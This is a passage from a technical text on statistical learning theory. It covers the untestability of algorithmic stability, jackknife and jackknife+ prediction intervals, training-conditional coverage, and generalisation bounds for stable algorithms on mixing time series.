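α ((1 − ν*)/(1 − ν))^(N/n).

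Kim and Barber prove that no valid black-box test can exceed this probability when the inputs and responses are continuous, even if the analyst resamples the data and runs the algorithm thousands of times. If N = n, even an algorithm that never changes its predictions gets a certificate with probability at most α/(1 − ν). For α = ν = 0.05, that is 0.053, hardly better than certifying at random with probability 0.05.

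The proof constructs an unstable algorithm that the test cannot recognise. It starts with a perfectly stable algorithm and picks a response value y* that the test has no chance of trying. It then alters the algorithm so that its predictions are wildly different whenever it has exactly n training points and one of them has response y*. It also alters the distribution so that a sample of n points contains y* with probability slightly above 0.05. The altered algorithm is not (0.05, t)-stable, so the test may certify it with probability at most 0.05. But about 95 per cent of data sets of size n do not contain y*, and on those the test gives the same result as for the original algorithm. The test therefore certifies the original with probability at most about 0.05/0.95.

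More data raise this limit only slowly. With N = 10n, the probability of certifying a perfectly stable algorithm is at most 0.084, and certifying it with certainty takes N = 59n. If the true rate of large changes is 1 per cent instead of zero, the probability is at most 0.57 even with 59n points. Knowing that the algorithm always returns a simple predictor, such as a linear function, helps little, because the difficulty lies in how the algorithm chooses the predictor.

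The construction with y* does not work if the responses and inputs can take only a few values, because the analyst can try them all. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the limits to this case and adds a constraint on computation. If the analyst can do only ten training runs on n points each, the probability of certifying a perfectly stable algorithm is at most 0.084, even with unlimited data, because a randomised algorithm may give unstable predictions only for certain random seeds, which ten runs are likely to miss.

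With n = N = 10,000, these ten runs use 100,000 training points in total, so they can include at most 100,000 different responses. If a million responses are possible, the limit from the shortage of labelled data is 0.058, almost as low as for continuous responses. That limit disappears for yes-or-no labels, but a similar one applies to the inputs unless they also have few possible values or the analyst has many unlabelled examples. Luo and Barber conclude that, when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only universally valid way to certify stability.

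They suggest studying partly transparent algorithms, such as a simple regression on features constructed by a complex black box. Testing at a smaller sample size is already possible. With 10,000 labelled points, an analyst can be sure of certifying a perfectly stable algorithm at n = 168, but this does not guarantee stability when the algorithm is trained on all 10,000. That guarantee requires either a proof, as for ridge regression and nearest neighbours, or a method such as bagging that makes any algorithm stable.

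## Prediction intervals from leave-one-out residuals

The jackknife uses all n points both to fit the predictor and to estimate its errors. If the algorithm is out-of-sample stable, the resulting interval has roughly the right coverage.

### The procedure

To build a jackknife interval with target coverage 1 − α:

1. For each i, train on the other n − 1 points and compute the leave-one-out residual sᵢ, the absolute error of that predictor at zᵢ.
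2. Sort the n residuals and let q be the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest.
3. Train on all n points to get f, and report the interval from f(Xₙ₊₁) − q to f(Xₙ₊₁) + q.

In the five-point ridge regression example with α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈0.8 × 6⌉ = 5, so q is the largest leave-one-out residual, 0.387. The full-data prediction at input 0.5 is 0.378, and the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.77. For α = 0.1 the rank would be 6, but there are only five residuals, so the interval is infinite. A finite interval with 90 per cent target coverage requires at least nine points.

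### Why training residuals are too small

The largest training residual in the same example is 0.296, which would give an interval about a quarter narrower, from 0.08 to 0.67. For ridge regression, the leave-one-out residual is the training residual divided by one minus the leverage. Without a penalty, the leverages sum to the number of coefficients. With 50 coefficients and 100 points, they average 1/2, so leave-one-out residuals are roughly twice as large as training residuals. With 100 or more coefficients, the training residuals are all zero.

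A leave-one-out residual has the same distribution as the error at a new point after training on n − 1 points. This alone does not make a prediction interval built from these residuals valid, because the interval is centred on a predictor trained on n points, which may behave differently from one trained on n − 1. The leave-one-out training sets also overlap almost completely, so an unlucky sample can make all n residuals too small.

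Barber and colleagues assume that deleting a training point moves the prediction by more than t with probability at most ν, both at the deleted point and at a new one. They show that the interval based on training residuals, widened by 2t on each side, then has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. The jackknife needs only the condition at the new point.

### The coverage theorem

Suppose that the n training points and the new point are exchangeable, that the algorithm ignores the order of its data, and that it has out-of-sample stability (ν, t). Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife interval, widened by t on each side, satisfies

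P(|Yₙ₊₁ − f(Xₙ₊₁)| ≤ q + t) ≥ 1 − α − 2√ν.

The bound holds even if the predictor is inaccurate. It has no 1/n term because the rank in step 2 uses n + 1. Jiang and colleagues use the ⌈(1 − α)n⌉-th smallest residual instead, so their lower bound on coverage is smaller by 1/n, which is 0.0005 for n = 2,000.

The proof adds the new point to the sample. For each of the n + 1 points, let rᵢ be its score under a predictor trained on the other n. We cannot compute r₁, …, rₙ, because their predictors are trained on data that include the unknown response Yₙ₊₁. The last score, rₙ₊₁ = |Yₙ₊₁ − f(Xₙ₊₁)|, is the error that the interval has to cover. All n + 1 scores are exchangeable, so the ranking argument for split conformal prediction shows that, for any α′, rₙ₊₁ is at most the ⌈(1 − α′)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the others with probability at least 1 − α′.

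The last step is to replace each rᵢ with the computable sᵢ. Their training sets both exclude zᵢ and differ only in that the one for rᵢ includes the new point. Swapping zᵢ and the new point turns this comparison into the one in the definition of out-of-sample stability. On exchangeable data, though not in a time series, the swap leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so rᵢ and sᵢ differ by more than t with probability at most ν.

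### The quantile lemma

We now know that each score probably changes little, but the interval depends on a quantile of all of them. Jiang and colleagues isolate the step that connects the two as a lemma. Let U₁, …, Uₙ and V₁, …, Vₙ be random numbers such that the probability of |Uᵢ − Vᵢ| > t, averaged over i, is at most ν. Then, with probability at least 1 − √ν,

(1 − a)-quantile of the U's ≤ (1 − a + √ν)-quantile of the V's + t.

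To see why, take n = 1,000, let c be the 950th smallest V, and suppose that the 900th smallest U exceeds c by more than t. At least 950 indices have Vᵢ ≤ c, but at most 899 have Uᵢ ≤ c + t. So at least 51 indices have Uᵢ > Vᵢ + t. In general, a violation at a level shift of b requires at least bn such indices. Their expected number is at most νn, so by Markov's inequality a violation has probability at most ν/b.

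For the theorem, the U's are the rᵢ and the V's are the sᵢ. The shift reduces the guaranteed coverage by b, and the possible violation reduces it by a further ν/b. The total reduction, b + ν/b, is smallest at b = √ν, where it equals 2√ν.

Markov's inequality is exact only when the changes cluster, with a fraction √ν of the scores changing in a fraction √ν of the samples. If about νn scores changed in every sample, the loss would be close to ν.

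### Five nearest neighbours and 2,000 points

The k-nearest-neighbours algorithm has out-of-sample stability (k/n, 0). With k = 5 and n = 2,000, ν is 0.0025 and √ν is 0.05, so the coverage loss is 0.1. An interval with a 90 per cent target is therefore guaranteed to have at least 80 per cent coverage without widening. The loss falls slowly as n grows, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 200,000 points.

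If the responses lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm also has stability (0, 1/k), so widening the interval by 0.2 on each side guarantees the full 90 per cent coverage.

For inputs on a line, the loss of 0.1 is far too pessimistic. The scores rᵢ and sᵢ can differ only if the new point is among the five nearest neighbours of zᵢ. This is true of at most five training points on each side of the new point, so at most 10 of the 2,000 scores change. The quantile therefore moves by at most 10 ranks, and the coverage is at least 0.9 − 10/2,001, or about 89.5 per cent. In high dimensions more scores can change, because one point can be among the nearest neighbours of many others.

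For the ridge regression with stability (0, 0.0026), widening the interval by 0.0026 at each end is enough for 90 per cent coverage. Even this widening is often unnecessary. If the density of the response given the input never exceeds c, the two strips added by widening the interval by t at each end contain the response with probability at most 2tc. With c = 4, leaving out the strips lowers coverage by at most 0.021.

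### Unstable algorithms

Without stability, the coverage can be zero. Barber and colleagues give an example in which every response is 0. The algorithm predicts 0 at any input in its training set and predicts the number of training points at any other input. With n = 100, every leave-one-out residual is 99 and the full-data prediction at a new input is 100, so the interval runs from 1 to 199 and never contains the response of 0.

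This agrees with the theorem. Deleting a point changes the score at a new input by exactly 1, so the algorithm has stability (0, 1), and widening the interval by 1 restores the coverage. But for an algorithm that predicts a thousand times the sample size, we would have to widen the interval by 1,000.

The jackknife can also fail with ordinary least squares, a less contrived example. Barber and colleagues simulated linear data with 100 training points and between 5 and 200 coefficients, choosing the smallest solution when several fitted equally well. The jackknife's coverage was close to its 90 per cent target when the number of coefficients was well below or well above 100, but fell to about 50 per cent at 100 coefficients. At that point, the full data determine the coefficients exactly, and fitting them may require very large values. Leaving out one point allows many perfect fits, from which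 the method picks the smallest, so the leave-one-out predictors tend to have smaller coefficients than the full-data predictor.

Such failures seem to be uncommon. The same researchers trained ridge regression, random forests and neural networks on 200 points at a time from three real data sets, on crime rates, blog comments and medical care. The jackknife's coverage was very close to 90 per cent.

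### The jackknife+

Barber and colleagues' jackknife+ removes the stability assumption by replacing the single centre f(Xₙ₊₁) with the n leave-one-out predictions at the new input. Let f₋ᵢ be the predictor trained without zᵢ. The interval runs

- from the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of the values f₋ᵢ(Xₙ₊₁) − sᵢ
- to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the values f₋ᵢ(Xₙ₊₁) + sᵢ.

If deleting a point hardly changes the prediction, this interval is nearly the same as the jackknife interval. In the five-point example with α = 0.2, the interval at input 0.5 runs from −0.07 to 0.71. It is as wide as before but slightly lower, because the point with the largest residual also raises the prediction. In the example where the algorithm predicts its sample size, all the leave-one-out predictions are 99, so the interval runs from 0 to 198 and contains the response.

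For exchangeable data and any algorithm that ignores the order of its data, the jackknife+ interval has coverage of at least 1 − 2α. The proof compares every pair among the n + 1 points, including the new one. For each pair, the algorithm is trained on all the other points, and its errors at the two are compared. If the interval misses Yₙ₊₁, the new point has the larger error in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its comparisons.

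Let m be the number of points with that many wins. Each has at most n + 1 − m opponents outside this group, so it must win at least m − α(n + 1) matches inside it. But a match has only one winner, so the average number of wins inside the group is at most (m − 1)/2. Therefore

m − α(n + 1) ≤ (m − 1)/2, and hence m ≤ 2α(n + 1) − 1.

By exchangeability, the new point is no more likely than any other to belong to the group, so the interval misses with probability below 2α.

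The factor of two is necessary. Barber and colleagues construct a case in which a share of nearly 2α of the points is hard to predict, and the interval misses almost all of these points. Each hard point has a larger error than all the easy points and about half of the other hard ones, which together make up about 1 − α of the other points. This requires pairwise comparisons, because in a single ranking of errors only a share of about α of the points could have larger errors than that many others.

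For the nearest-neighbour example with k = 5 and n = 2,000, the jackknife+ guarantees 80 per cent coverage at α = 0.1, the same as the jackknife theorem but without using stability. At α = 0.05 it guarantees 90 per cent, whereas the jackknife theorem guarantees 85. Stability improves the jackknife+ guarantee too. If deleting a training point moves the prediction itself by more than t with probability at most ν, the interval widened by 2t has coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. In the simulation with 100 points and 100 coefficients, the jackknife+ kept its coverage at about 90 per cent with slightly wider intervals.

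A more conservative variant, the jackknife-minmax, uses an interval from the smallest leave-one-out prediction minus q to the largest plus q. It guarantees 1 − α coverage without assuming stability, but Barber and colleagues found its intervals generally too wide.

### Coverage for the training set in hand

All these guarantees average over training sets. In practice an analyst often collects one sample, trains once and makes thousands of predictions. What matters then is the miss rate for that sample S,

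α(S) = P(Yₙ₊₁ ∉ C(Xₙ₊₁) | S).

Average coverage of 90 per cent means only that α(S) averages at most 0.1, so it could be 0 for nine training sets in ten and 1 for the tenth.

Split conformal prediction excludes this without any stability assumption. Once the predictor is fixed, the held-out residuals are independent, and a bound of Hoeffding's type shows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

α(S) ≤ α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

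where m is the number of held-out points. With m = 1,000 and α = 0.1, at least 95 per cent of training sets therefore give coverage of 86 per cent or more.

The jackknife+ has no such guarantee. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) proves that for any distribution whose inputs never repeat, there is an algorithm for which α(S) ≥ 1 − 1/n² with probability at least α − 6√(ln n/n). With a million points and α = 0.1, at least 7.7 per cent of training sets then give intervals that almost never contain the new response. The paper proves the same for full conformal prediction, which retrains the algorithm with every candidate value of the new response.

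This can happen with a simple algorithm. Suppose every response is 0 and the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. To predict at x, the algorithm adds x to the sum of its training inputs and keeps only the part after the decimal point. It predicts 0 if the result is below 0.09 and 1 otherwise. When we leave out zᵢ and predict at xᵢ, the sum is the total of all n inputs, whatever i is. The leave-one-out residuals are therefore all 0 on 9 per cent of training sets and all 1 on the rest.

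Suppose n = 10,000, α = 0.1 and the training set is one of the 9 per cent. The sums differ between leave-one-out predictors, so at a new input about 900 of them predict 0 and 9,100 predict 1. The lower end of the jackknife+ interval is the 1,000th smallest prediction, which is 1, and the interval almost never contains the response. On all other training sets it always does. The average coverage is 91 per cent, above the target, but about one analyst in eleven gets a useless interval. The algorithm is unstable, since deleting a point changes the prediction at a new input with probability about 0.16.

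Stability prevents this by making the n leave-one-out residuals behave almost like residuals on a fresh test sample for the single predictor trained on S. The argument resembles the earlier one for the leave-one-out error, but with the loss replaced by an indicator that equals 1 when the score exceeds a fixed threshold. The share of leave-one-out residuals above the threshold is then close to the probability that the predictor's error exceeds it. Because the indicator can jump even when the score barely changes, the argument also requires either widening the interval slightly or assuming that the response's probability is not concentrated in a narrow range of values.

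Steinberger and Leeb (2018) used this closeness in *Conditional Predictive Inference for High-Dimensional Stable Algorithms* to show that α(S) is near its target for most training sets. They assume independent data, a stable algorithm and an estimation error that stays bounded but need not shrink to zero, so their results cover linear models in which the number of coefficients grows in proportion to n. Their criterion also excludes intervals that are much too wide. *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) shows that the jackknife and the jackknife+ become equivalent in large samples when the algorithm is stable. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) gives a similar result, that slightly widened jackknife intervals become equivalent to full conformal sets that use out-of-sample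 errors as scores.

Liang and Barber proved a bound for the jackknife+ that holds at any sample size, but it requires the algorithm to meet a strong condition, that its predictions stay stable when many points are added at once. Their proof adds m imaginary test points to the sample and estimates α(S) by the share of them that the interval misses, which is accurate only if m is large. It then compares each leave-one-out predictor with one also trained on the m extra points. If adding 10,000 points to a sample of about 10,000 never moves a prediction by more than t, then for α = 0.1 the interval widened by 2t has α(S) below 0.146 on at least 97 per cent of training sets. In the limit of large n, stability to a single deletion is enough, because m can grow so slowly that the sum of the m small changes still tends to zero.

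An analyst who cannot establish stability can delete larger pieces. The CV+ method divides the data into K folds and applies the jackknife+ formula with predictors that each leave out a whole fold, which then serves as a held-out set. Bian and Barber show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

α(S) ≤ 2α + √(2K ln(K/δ)/n).

With five folds, 10,000 points, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.168. With half the data held out and α = 0.1, split conformal prediction has a limit of 0.117, but it trains its predictor on 5,000 points instead of 8,000.

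## Uniform stability when the data are dependent

The bounds on the generalisation gap do not apply directly to time series. But in many series, observations far apart in time carry almost no information about each other, and this is enough for a weaker form of the bounds to hold for stable algorithms.

### Stationary and mixing sequences

A sequence is *stationary* if a run of consecutive points has the same joint distribution wherever the run starts. For example, suppose each day is wet (1) or dry (0), the first day is wet with probability 1/2, and each later day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9. This sequence is stationary, whereas a series of steadily rising prices is not.

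Stationarity does not limit dependence. If a single coin toss decided the weather for all time, the sequence would be stationary, but 10,000 days of data would contain no more information than one. Mixing conditions exclude such cases. Let B describe everything that happened up to some time, and let A be an event that concerns only times at least k steps later. Mohri and Rostamizadeh use the coefficients

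β(k) = E_B[max_A |P(A | B) − P(A)|],  φ(k) = max_{A,B} |P(A | B) − P(A)|.

The sequence is β-mixing if β(k) tends to zero as k grows, and φ-mixing if φ(k) does. Since β(k) averages over possible pasts while φ(k) takes the worst past, β(k) ≤ φ(k).

In the weather model, a wet day today raises the probability of a wet day k days later from 1/2 to 1/2 + 0.8ᵏ/2. Both coefficients therefore equal 0.8ᵏ/2, which is 0.4 for the next day and 0.054 after ten days. The model is a Markov chain, so the future depends on the past only through the present. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a bound of the same form, β(k) ≤ C|λ₂|ᵏ, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the transition matrix other than 1 (here 0.8).

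Dependence can also stop completely after a fixed number of steps. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, use a moving average of order t, in which each error is the sum of t + 1 consecutive noise terms. Errors more than t steps apart share no noise terms, so φ(k) = 0 for k > t.

Some common models are β-mixing but not φ-mixing. One example is a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus Gaussian noise. Starting from a million, the series takes more than a hundred steps to return to its usual range, and the starting value can be arbitrarily large, so φ(k) = 1 for every k. But such starting values are extremely rare, and β(k) still shrinks exponentially.

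The coefficients are hard to obtain from data. In *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024) point out that there is no practical way to find the decay rate of an unknown process, or even to determine whether the process mixes, without already knowing something about it, such as that it is Gaussian or Markov.

### The swap that fails

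The classical proof replaces E[c(A(S), zᵢ)] with E[c(A(Sⁱ), z′)], where z′ is a fresh point in position i. This is valid for independent data because zᵢ and z′ have the same relationship to the other n − 1 points. In the weather model, if the days before and after day i are both wet, day i is wet with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 99 per cent, but z′ is wet only half the time. An isolated dry day in a wet spell is therefore much more common in Sⁱ than in S, so the two expectations can differ.

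Under squared loss, the mean predictor's expected gap on stationary data is twice the variance of the sample mean, if the test point is independent of the sample. For independent labels with variance 1/4, that is 0.5/n. In the weather model, the variance of the mean is about nine times as large because neighbouring days tend to have the same label, so the expected gap is about 4.5/n. That is more than the algorithm's γ of just under 2/n, so γ no longer bounds the expected gap.

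### Two meanings of risk

With dependent data, the risk of a trained predictor can mean two things. It can be the expected loss at the next point, given the sample:

R(A(S)) = E[c(A(S), zₙ₊₁) | S].

It can instead be the expected loss at a point that has the same distribution but is independent of the sample. For independent data the two are equal.

The risk at an independent point and the risk at the next time step can be far apart on a given sample. If a predictor always predicts "wet" and the loss for a wrong answer is 1, its risk at an independent point is 1/2, but its risk tomorrow is 0.1 if today is wet and 0.9 if today is dry.

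Mohri and Rostamizadeh note that all the earlier machine-learning studies they knew of, even those on time series prediction, used the independent point. They consider the next point more realistic and state their main theorem for it. The independent point is still a reasonable model when the predictor will be used on a separate series or long after training ends.

### Discarding the neighbours

Mohri and Rostamizadeh restore the swap by removing the points that carry information about zᵢ. The argument compares the loss at zᵢ with the loss at the next point, zₙ₊₁, in three steps:

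1. Discard the b points on each side of zᵢ and the last b points of the sample. What remains is at most four blocks (the points before the first gap, zᵢ itself, the points after the second gap, and zₙ₊₁), with at least b missing points between neighbouring blocks.
2. Pay for the discards through stability. Each of the two losses changes by at most 3bγ, so together they cost 6bγ.
3. Treat the blocks as independent, at the price of a mixing term. The points within each block can stay as dependent as they were. Now zᵢ and zₙ₊₁ can be swapped, which costs another γ.

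Step 3 uses the *independent-block technique*, which Sergei Bernstein introduced in 1927 and Bin Yu developed for β-mixing sequences in 1994. For a quantity between 0 and M that depends on μ blocks separated by gaps of b points, pretending that the blocks are independent changes the expected value by at most (μ − 1)Mβ(b). With four blocks, that suggests 3β(b)M, and the Mohri and Rostamizadeh preprint of 2008 arrives at

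|E[gap]| ≤ (6b + 1)γ + 3β(b)M.

We can overwrite the unwanted points with a fixed dummy point instead of deleting them. A bound γ on the effect of replacement is then enough, so we don't need to assume stability under deletion.

Two details need correcting. The preprint and the published paper both state the result for E|gap|, but their proofs bound only |E[gap]|. The stated result fails for a predictor fixed in advance and independent data, because the right-hand side is then zero while the gap on a typical sample is not. Also, the difference between two losses can range from −M to M, which is twice the range that the block lemma allows. Handling the two losses separately gives (6b + 2)γ + 4β(b)M, which is only slightly larger. If the test point is independent, nothing needs to be discarded at the end of the sample, and the same count gives (4b + 2)γ + 3β(b)M.

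A larger b weakens the dependence between blocks but changes the predictor more. The table shows the terms of the 2008 bound for γ = 0.0001, M = 1 and β(b) = b⁻².

| b | Stability term | Mixing term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0031 | 0.1200 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 0.0061 | 0.0300 | 0.036 |
| 22 | 0.0133 | 0.0062 | 0.0195 |
| 27 | 0.0163 | 0.0041 | 0.0204 |
| 50 | 0.0301 | 0.0012 | 0.031 |

The bound is smallest at b = 22, where it is about 0.02, and b = 27 gives almost the same value. For independent data the bound would be 0.0001, so the dependence makes it about 200 times larger. In general, if β(b) is proportional to b⁻ʳ, the best b grows like γ^(−1/(r+1)) and the bound shrinks like γ^(r/(r+1)). For r = 2 and γ of order 1/n, the bound shrinks like n^(−2/3).

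The true gap is often far smaller than the bound. For the mean predictor in the weather model with n = 10,000, the bound is smallest at b = 25, where it is 0.036, while the actual expected gap is 0.00045. The proof adds the worst-case change in the loss, γ, for every discarded point, although few of these changes would move the loss in the same direction. The bound is closer to the true gap when the dependence is short-range. For a moving average of order 5, discarding five points on each side leaves no mixing term, and with γ = 0.0001 the bound is 0.0031.

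### High probability under φ-mixing

To bound the gap on a single sample, Mohri and Rostamizadeh replace McDiarmid's inequality with a version for dependent data that Leonid Kontorovich and Kavita Ramanan published in 2008. Replacing zᵢ affects the gap directly, by at most some amount L. It also changes what we should expect of all later points, and φ(k) limits this indirect effect at lag k. The total effect is at most DL, where

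D = 1 + 2 Σₖ φ(k).

This step needs φ-mixing because the bounded-differences argument requires a bound on the effect of each point that holds for every possible past, and a β coefficient bounds that effect only on average over pasts. β-mixing is enough for the bound on the expected gap.

In terms of replacement stability, the resulting theorem states that for every b

P(|gap| > ε + (6b + 1)γ + 6Mφ(b)) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε² / (nD²L²)), with L = 2(b + 1)γ + 2Mφ(b) + M/n.

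When φ = 0 and b = 0, this is the classical bound except for the factor 2, which accounts for deviations in both directions. With φ(k) = k⁻², γ = 0.0001, M = 1, n = 10,000 and a failure probability of 0.05, the best b is 27 and the bound is about 4.9, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1.

For kernel ridge regression, Mohri and Rostamizadeh insert γ = 4κ²B²/(λn), the constant that holds when predictions stay within the range of the labels. Suppose φ(k) = φ₀k⁻ʳ with r > 1, and let u = r/(r + 1). Their 2008 corollary then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

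R ≤ Rₙ + γ + 3M′γᵘ + (1 + 2φ₀r/(r − 1)) (M + nγ + nM′γᵘ) √(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where M = κ²B²/λ + B² and M′ = 2(r + 1)φ₀M/(rφ₀M)ᵘ. The term nM′γᵘ dominates. With κ = B = λ = φ₀ = 1, r = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side exceeds the training error by about 36, while the squared error can't exceed 2.25. Because the bound falls only like n^(−1/6), it takes more than a hundred billion points to get below that limit.

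A more basic problem is that the theorem is false for the next point. A predictor that always predicts "wet" does not depend on the data, so γ = 0, and b can be so large that φ(b) is negligible. In the weather model, D = 5, and for n = 10,000 the theorem implies that the gap exceeds 0.1 with probability below 0.001. But the training error is close to 0.5 and the risk tomorrow is 0.1 or 0.9, so the gap is about 0.4 on practically every sample.

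The error is in the lemma that compares the two meanings of risk. The proof removes the last b points from the training set, but it also stops conditioning on them when it computes the expected loss at zₙ₊₁. Removing them from training has little effect if the algorithm is stable, but no longer conditioning on them can change the expected loss substantially, because today's weather affects tomorrow's whether or not the algorithm trained on it. The two risks do agree closely on average over samples (0.1 and 0.9 average to 0.5), so the bound on the expected gap still holds.

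For an independent test point, the theorem holds and can be improved. The b in L is there only to handle the next point. Without it, replacing one training point changes the gap directly by at most 2γ + M/n, as in the classical proof, and with probability at least 1 − δ

R ≤ Rₙ + (4b + 2)γ + 3β(b)M + D(2nγ + M) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

In the numerical example, this gives 0.17 instead of 4.9, compared with 0.037 for independent data. For ridge regression at λ = 1 with predictions clipped to [0, 1], it gives about 0.73, compared with 0.16 for independent data. If the test point comes k steps after the end of the sample, adding Mφ(k) makes the bound valid on the same samples. In the weather model, the added term is 0.4 for tomorrow, however much data there is, and 0.054 for ten days ahead.

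When γ is of order 1/n and r > 1, this bound shrinks like 1/√n, the usual rate for independent data. Fu, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms with Stationary Mixing Process*, prove the same rate up to a logarithmic factor under ψ-mixing, a stronger condition than φ-mixing. They replace the bounded-differences inequality with a bound on the moments of sums of weakly dependent terms.

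### A bound for β-mixing data

Gaussian autoregressions are not φ-mixing, so they need a different route to a high-probability bound. Mohri and Rostamizadeh divide the whole sample into μ pairs of blocks. They keep the first a points of each pair and ignore the next b, so (a + b)μ = n. If the kept blocks were independent, McDiarmid's inequality would apply with whole blocks in place of single points. By the block lemma, pretending that they are adds at most (μ − 1)β(b) to the failure probability. For a test point independent of the sample, the result is

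P(|gap| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε′²n / (2aγn + (a + b)M)²) + (μ − 1)β(b),

where ε′ = ε − μbM/n − 2μbγ − aγ. The subtracted terms pay for the ignored points, for training without them, and for the expected gap. (The printed version lacks the factor 2, because its proof again treats a bound on |E[gap]| as one on E|gap|.)

Unlike the exponential, the term (μ − 1)β(b) doesn't shrink as ε grows. For β(b) = b⁻ʳ and γ of order 1/n, the best choice of blocks gives a bound of order

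n^(−1/4 + 1/(2(r+1))),

which is n^(−1/8) for r = 3. Ignoring constants, that is 0.32 for n = 10,000, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 million points. The failure probability can't be smaller than the same quantity, so 95 per cent confidence takes about 26 billion. Even if r is very large, the rate never becomes better than n^(−1/4), although the data are then almost independent.

Part of this slowness is avoidable. For μ blocks, McDiarmid's inequality gives n²/μ in the exponent where the theorem has only n, so the theorem loses a factor of a + b. If we keep this factor and choose about √n pairs of blocks with b of order n^(1/4), every term for r = 3, including the failure probability, is of order n^(−1/4). By the same calculation, 95 per cent confidence requires 160,000 points.

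### Dependence described by a graph

An analyst can list which points depend on each other instead of measuring how strong the dependence is. In a dependency graph, each data point is a vertex, and any two groups of points with no edge between them are independent. Zhang and Amini (2022) argue in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* that deciding whether two points are dependent is often much easier than estimating a mixing coefficient.

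The stability argument extends directly to dependent data. *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (2019) shows that if no point has more than Δ neighbours, 2(Δ + 1) changes to the training data are enough to remove the dependence between a point and the rest. Each change alters the loss by at most γ. In a moving average of order t, a point has up to 2t neighbours, so the total change is at most (4t + 2)γ, the same bound as discarding t points on each side gives.

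For concentration, Zhang and Amini present a version of McDiarmid's inequality for graphs without cycles. If replacing any point changes a function by at most L, it has

n_T L² + 4n_E L²

in place of nL², where n_T is the number of separate trees and n_E the number of edges. A moving average of order 1 gives a single chain with n − 1 edges, so deviations are at most about twice as large as for independent data. For order t, we can merge each run of t points into one vertex, which again produces a chain, and the factor becomes 2√t. For t = 25 that is 10, whereas the φ-mixing inequality allows a factor of up to 51.

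A graph shows only whether points are dependent, not how strongly, so a bound based on it doesn't improve when dependence weakens but never vanishes. In the weather model, every pair of days is at least slightly dependent, so every vertex has n − 1 neighbours. The 2nγ term is then at least of constant order for the usual γ of 1/n.

### Conversions from online learning

Two papers from 2024 bound the gap on mixing data without requiring the algorithm to be stable. Both analyse an imaginary game. In round t, an online learner chooses a probability distribution over predictors, using only earlier data. It then pays the loss at zₜ minus the risk, averaged over its chosen distribution. The trained predictor A(S), if it played every round, would pay an average of Rₙ − R, which is minus the gap. Hence

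gap = (regret of the learner)/n − (average cost of the learner),

where the regret is the learner's total cost minus that of A(S). With independent data, the learner's expected cost in each round is zero, because it chose before seeing zₜ. Any online method with a small regret therefore proves that the gap is small. Nobody has to run it.

With dependent data, the past gives away something about zₜ, and the learner's expected cost need not be zero. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, solve this by delaying the learner's information by d steps. For losses between 0 and 1, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ

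gap ≤ regret/n + ρ(d) + √(2d ln(1/δ)/n),

where ρ(d) is the most by which any past, d steps back, can lower the expected loss of a fixed predictor below its risk. The delay also multiplies the usual regret by about √d, so the sample is in effect reduced from n points to n/d. If ρ(d) falls exponentially, a delay proportional to ln n is enough, and the usual rate of 1/√n survives up to a logarithmic factor. If it falls like d⁻ʳ, the rate is n^(−r/(1+2r)). For r = 3 that is n^(−3/7), much faster than n^(−1/8).

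Chatterjee and colleagues replace the delay with two conditions: the learner's successive choices must be close together, and the loss must be Lipschitz. The first condition is again a form of stability, now required of the imaginary learner, and they prove that exponential weights, a standard method, satisfies it. Their bound on the expected gap uses β(k) and their high-probability bound uses φ(k), as in the stability proofs.

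Abélès and colleagues say that their condition follows from β-mixing, while Chatterjee and colleagues call it much stronger than their own. Each is partly right. The condition concerns only the losses, which may depend on the past far less than the data do, but it must hold for every past, as φ-mixing must, and β-mixing does not ensure that. For example, in the Gaussian autoregression, let the loss be 1 when the value is positive and 0 otherwise. After a sufficiently negative value, the expected loss d steps later is still close to 0 instead of 1/2, so ρ(d) = 1/2 for every d.

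Dropping the stability assumption can also rule out some algorithms. With exponential weights, the regret grows with the relative entropy between the algorithm's output distribution and a prior fixed before seeing the data. Ridge regression returns a single predictor from a continuum, so under any continuous prior this relative entropy is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Stability bounds do cover such algorithms. They can also cover training that proceeds one point at a time. *Online Regularized Learning Algorithms in RKHS with β- and φ-Mixing Sequences* (2025) studies this kind of training directly for kernel methods and gives convergence rates for both exponential and polynomial mixing.

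The stability bounds above assume that the loss at time t depends only on the pair zₜ, but many forecasting models, such as autoregressions and recurrent neural networks, also use earlier observations to make each prediction. Abélès and colleagues also use the delayed game to extend their bound to such models, provided that the influence of old observations on the prediction fades at a known rate. The delay then has to be long enough for both this influence and the dependence in the data to become small.

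## Why leave-one-out intervals fail on time series

The jackknife uses the error at each left-out training point to estimate the error at a new point. In a time series, most left-out points have neighbours on both sides in the training data, but the new point has only earlier ones. Leave-one-out residuals can therefore be much smaller than the error at the new point, even if the algorithm is stable.

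### Predictors with memory

A predictor with memory L takes the last L observations and any current information as input. Jiang and colleagues give the example of predicting electricity consumption from current weather, recent weather and recent consumption. In a pure autoregression, the input is only the last L responses.

Such a predictor is still a function from inputs to responses if we count the earlier observations as part of the input. The algorithm can still ignore the order of the training pairs, because each pair includes the observations that came before it.

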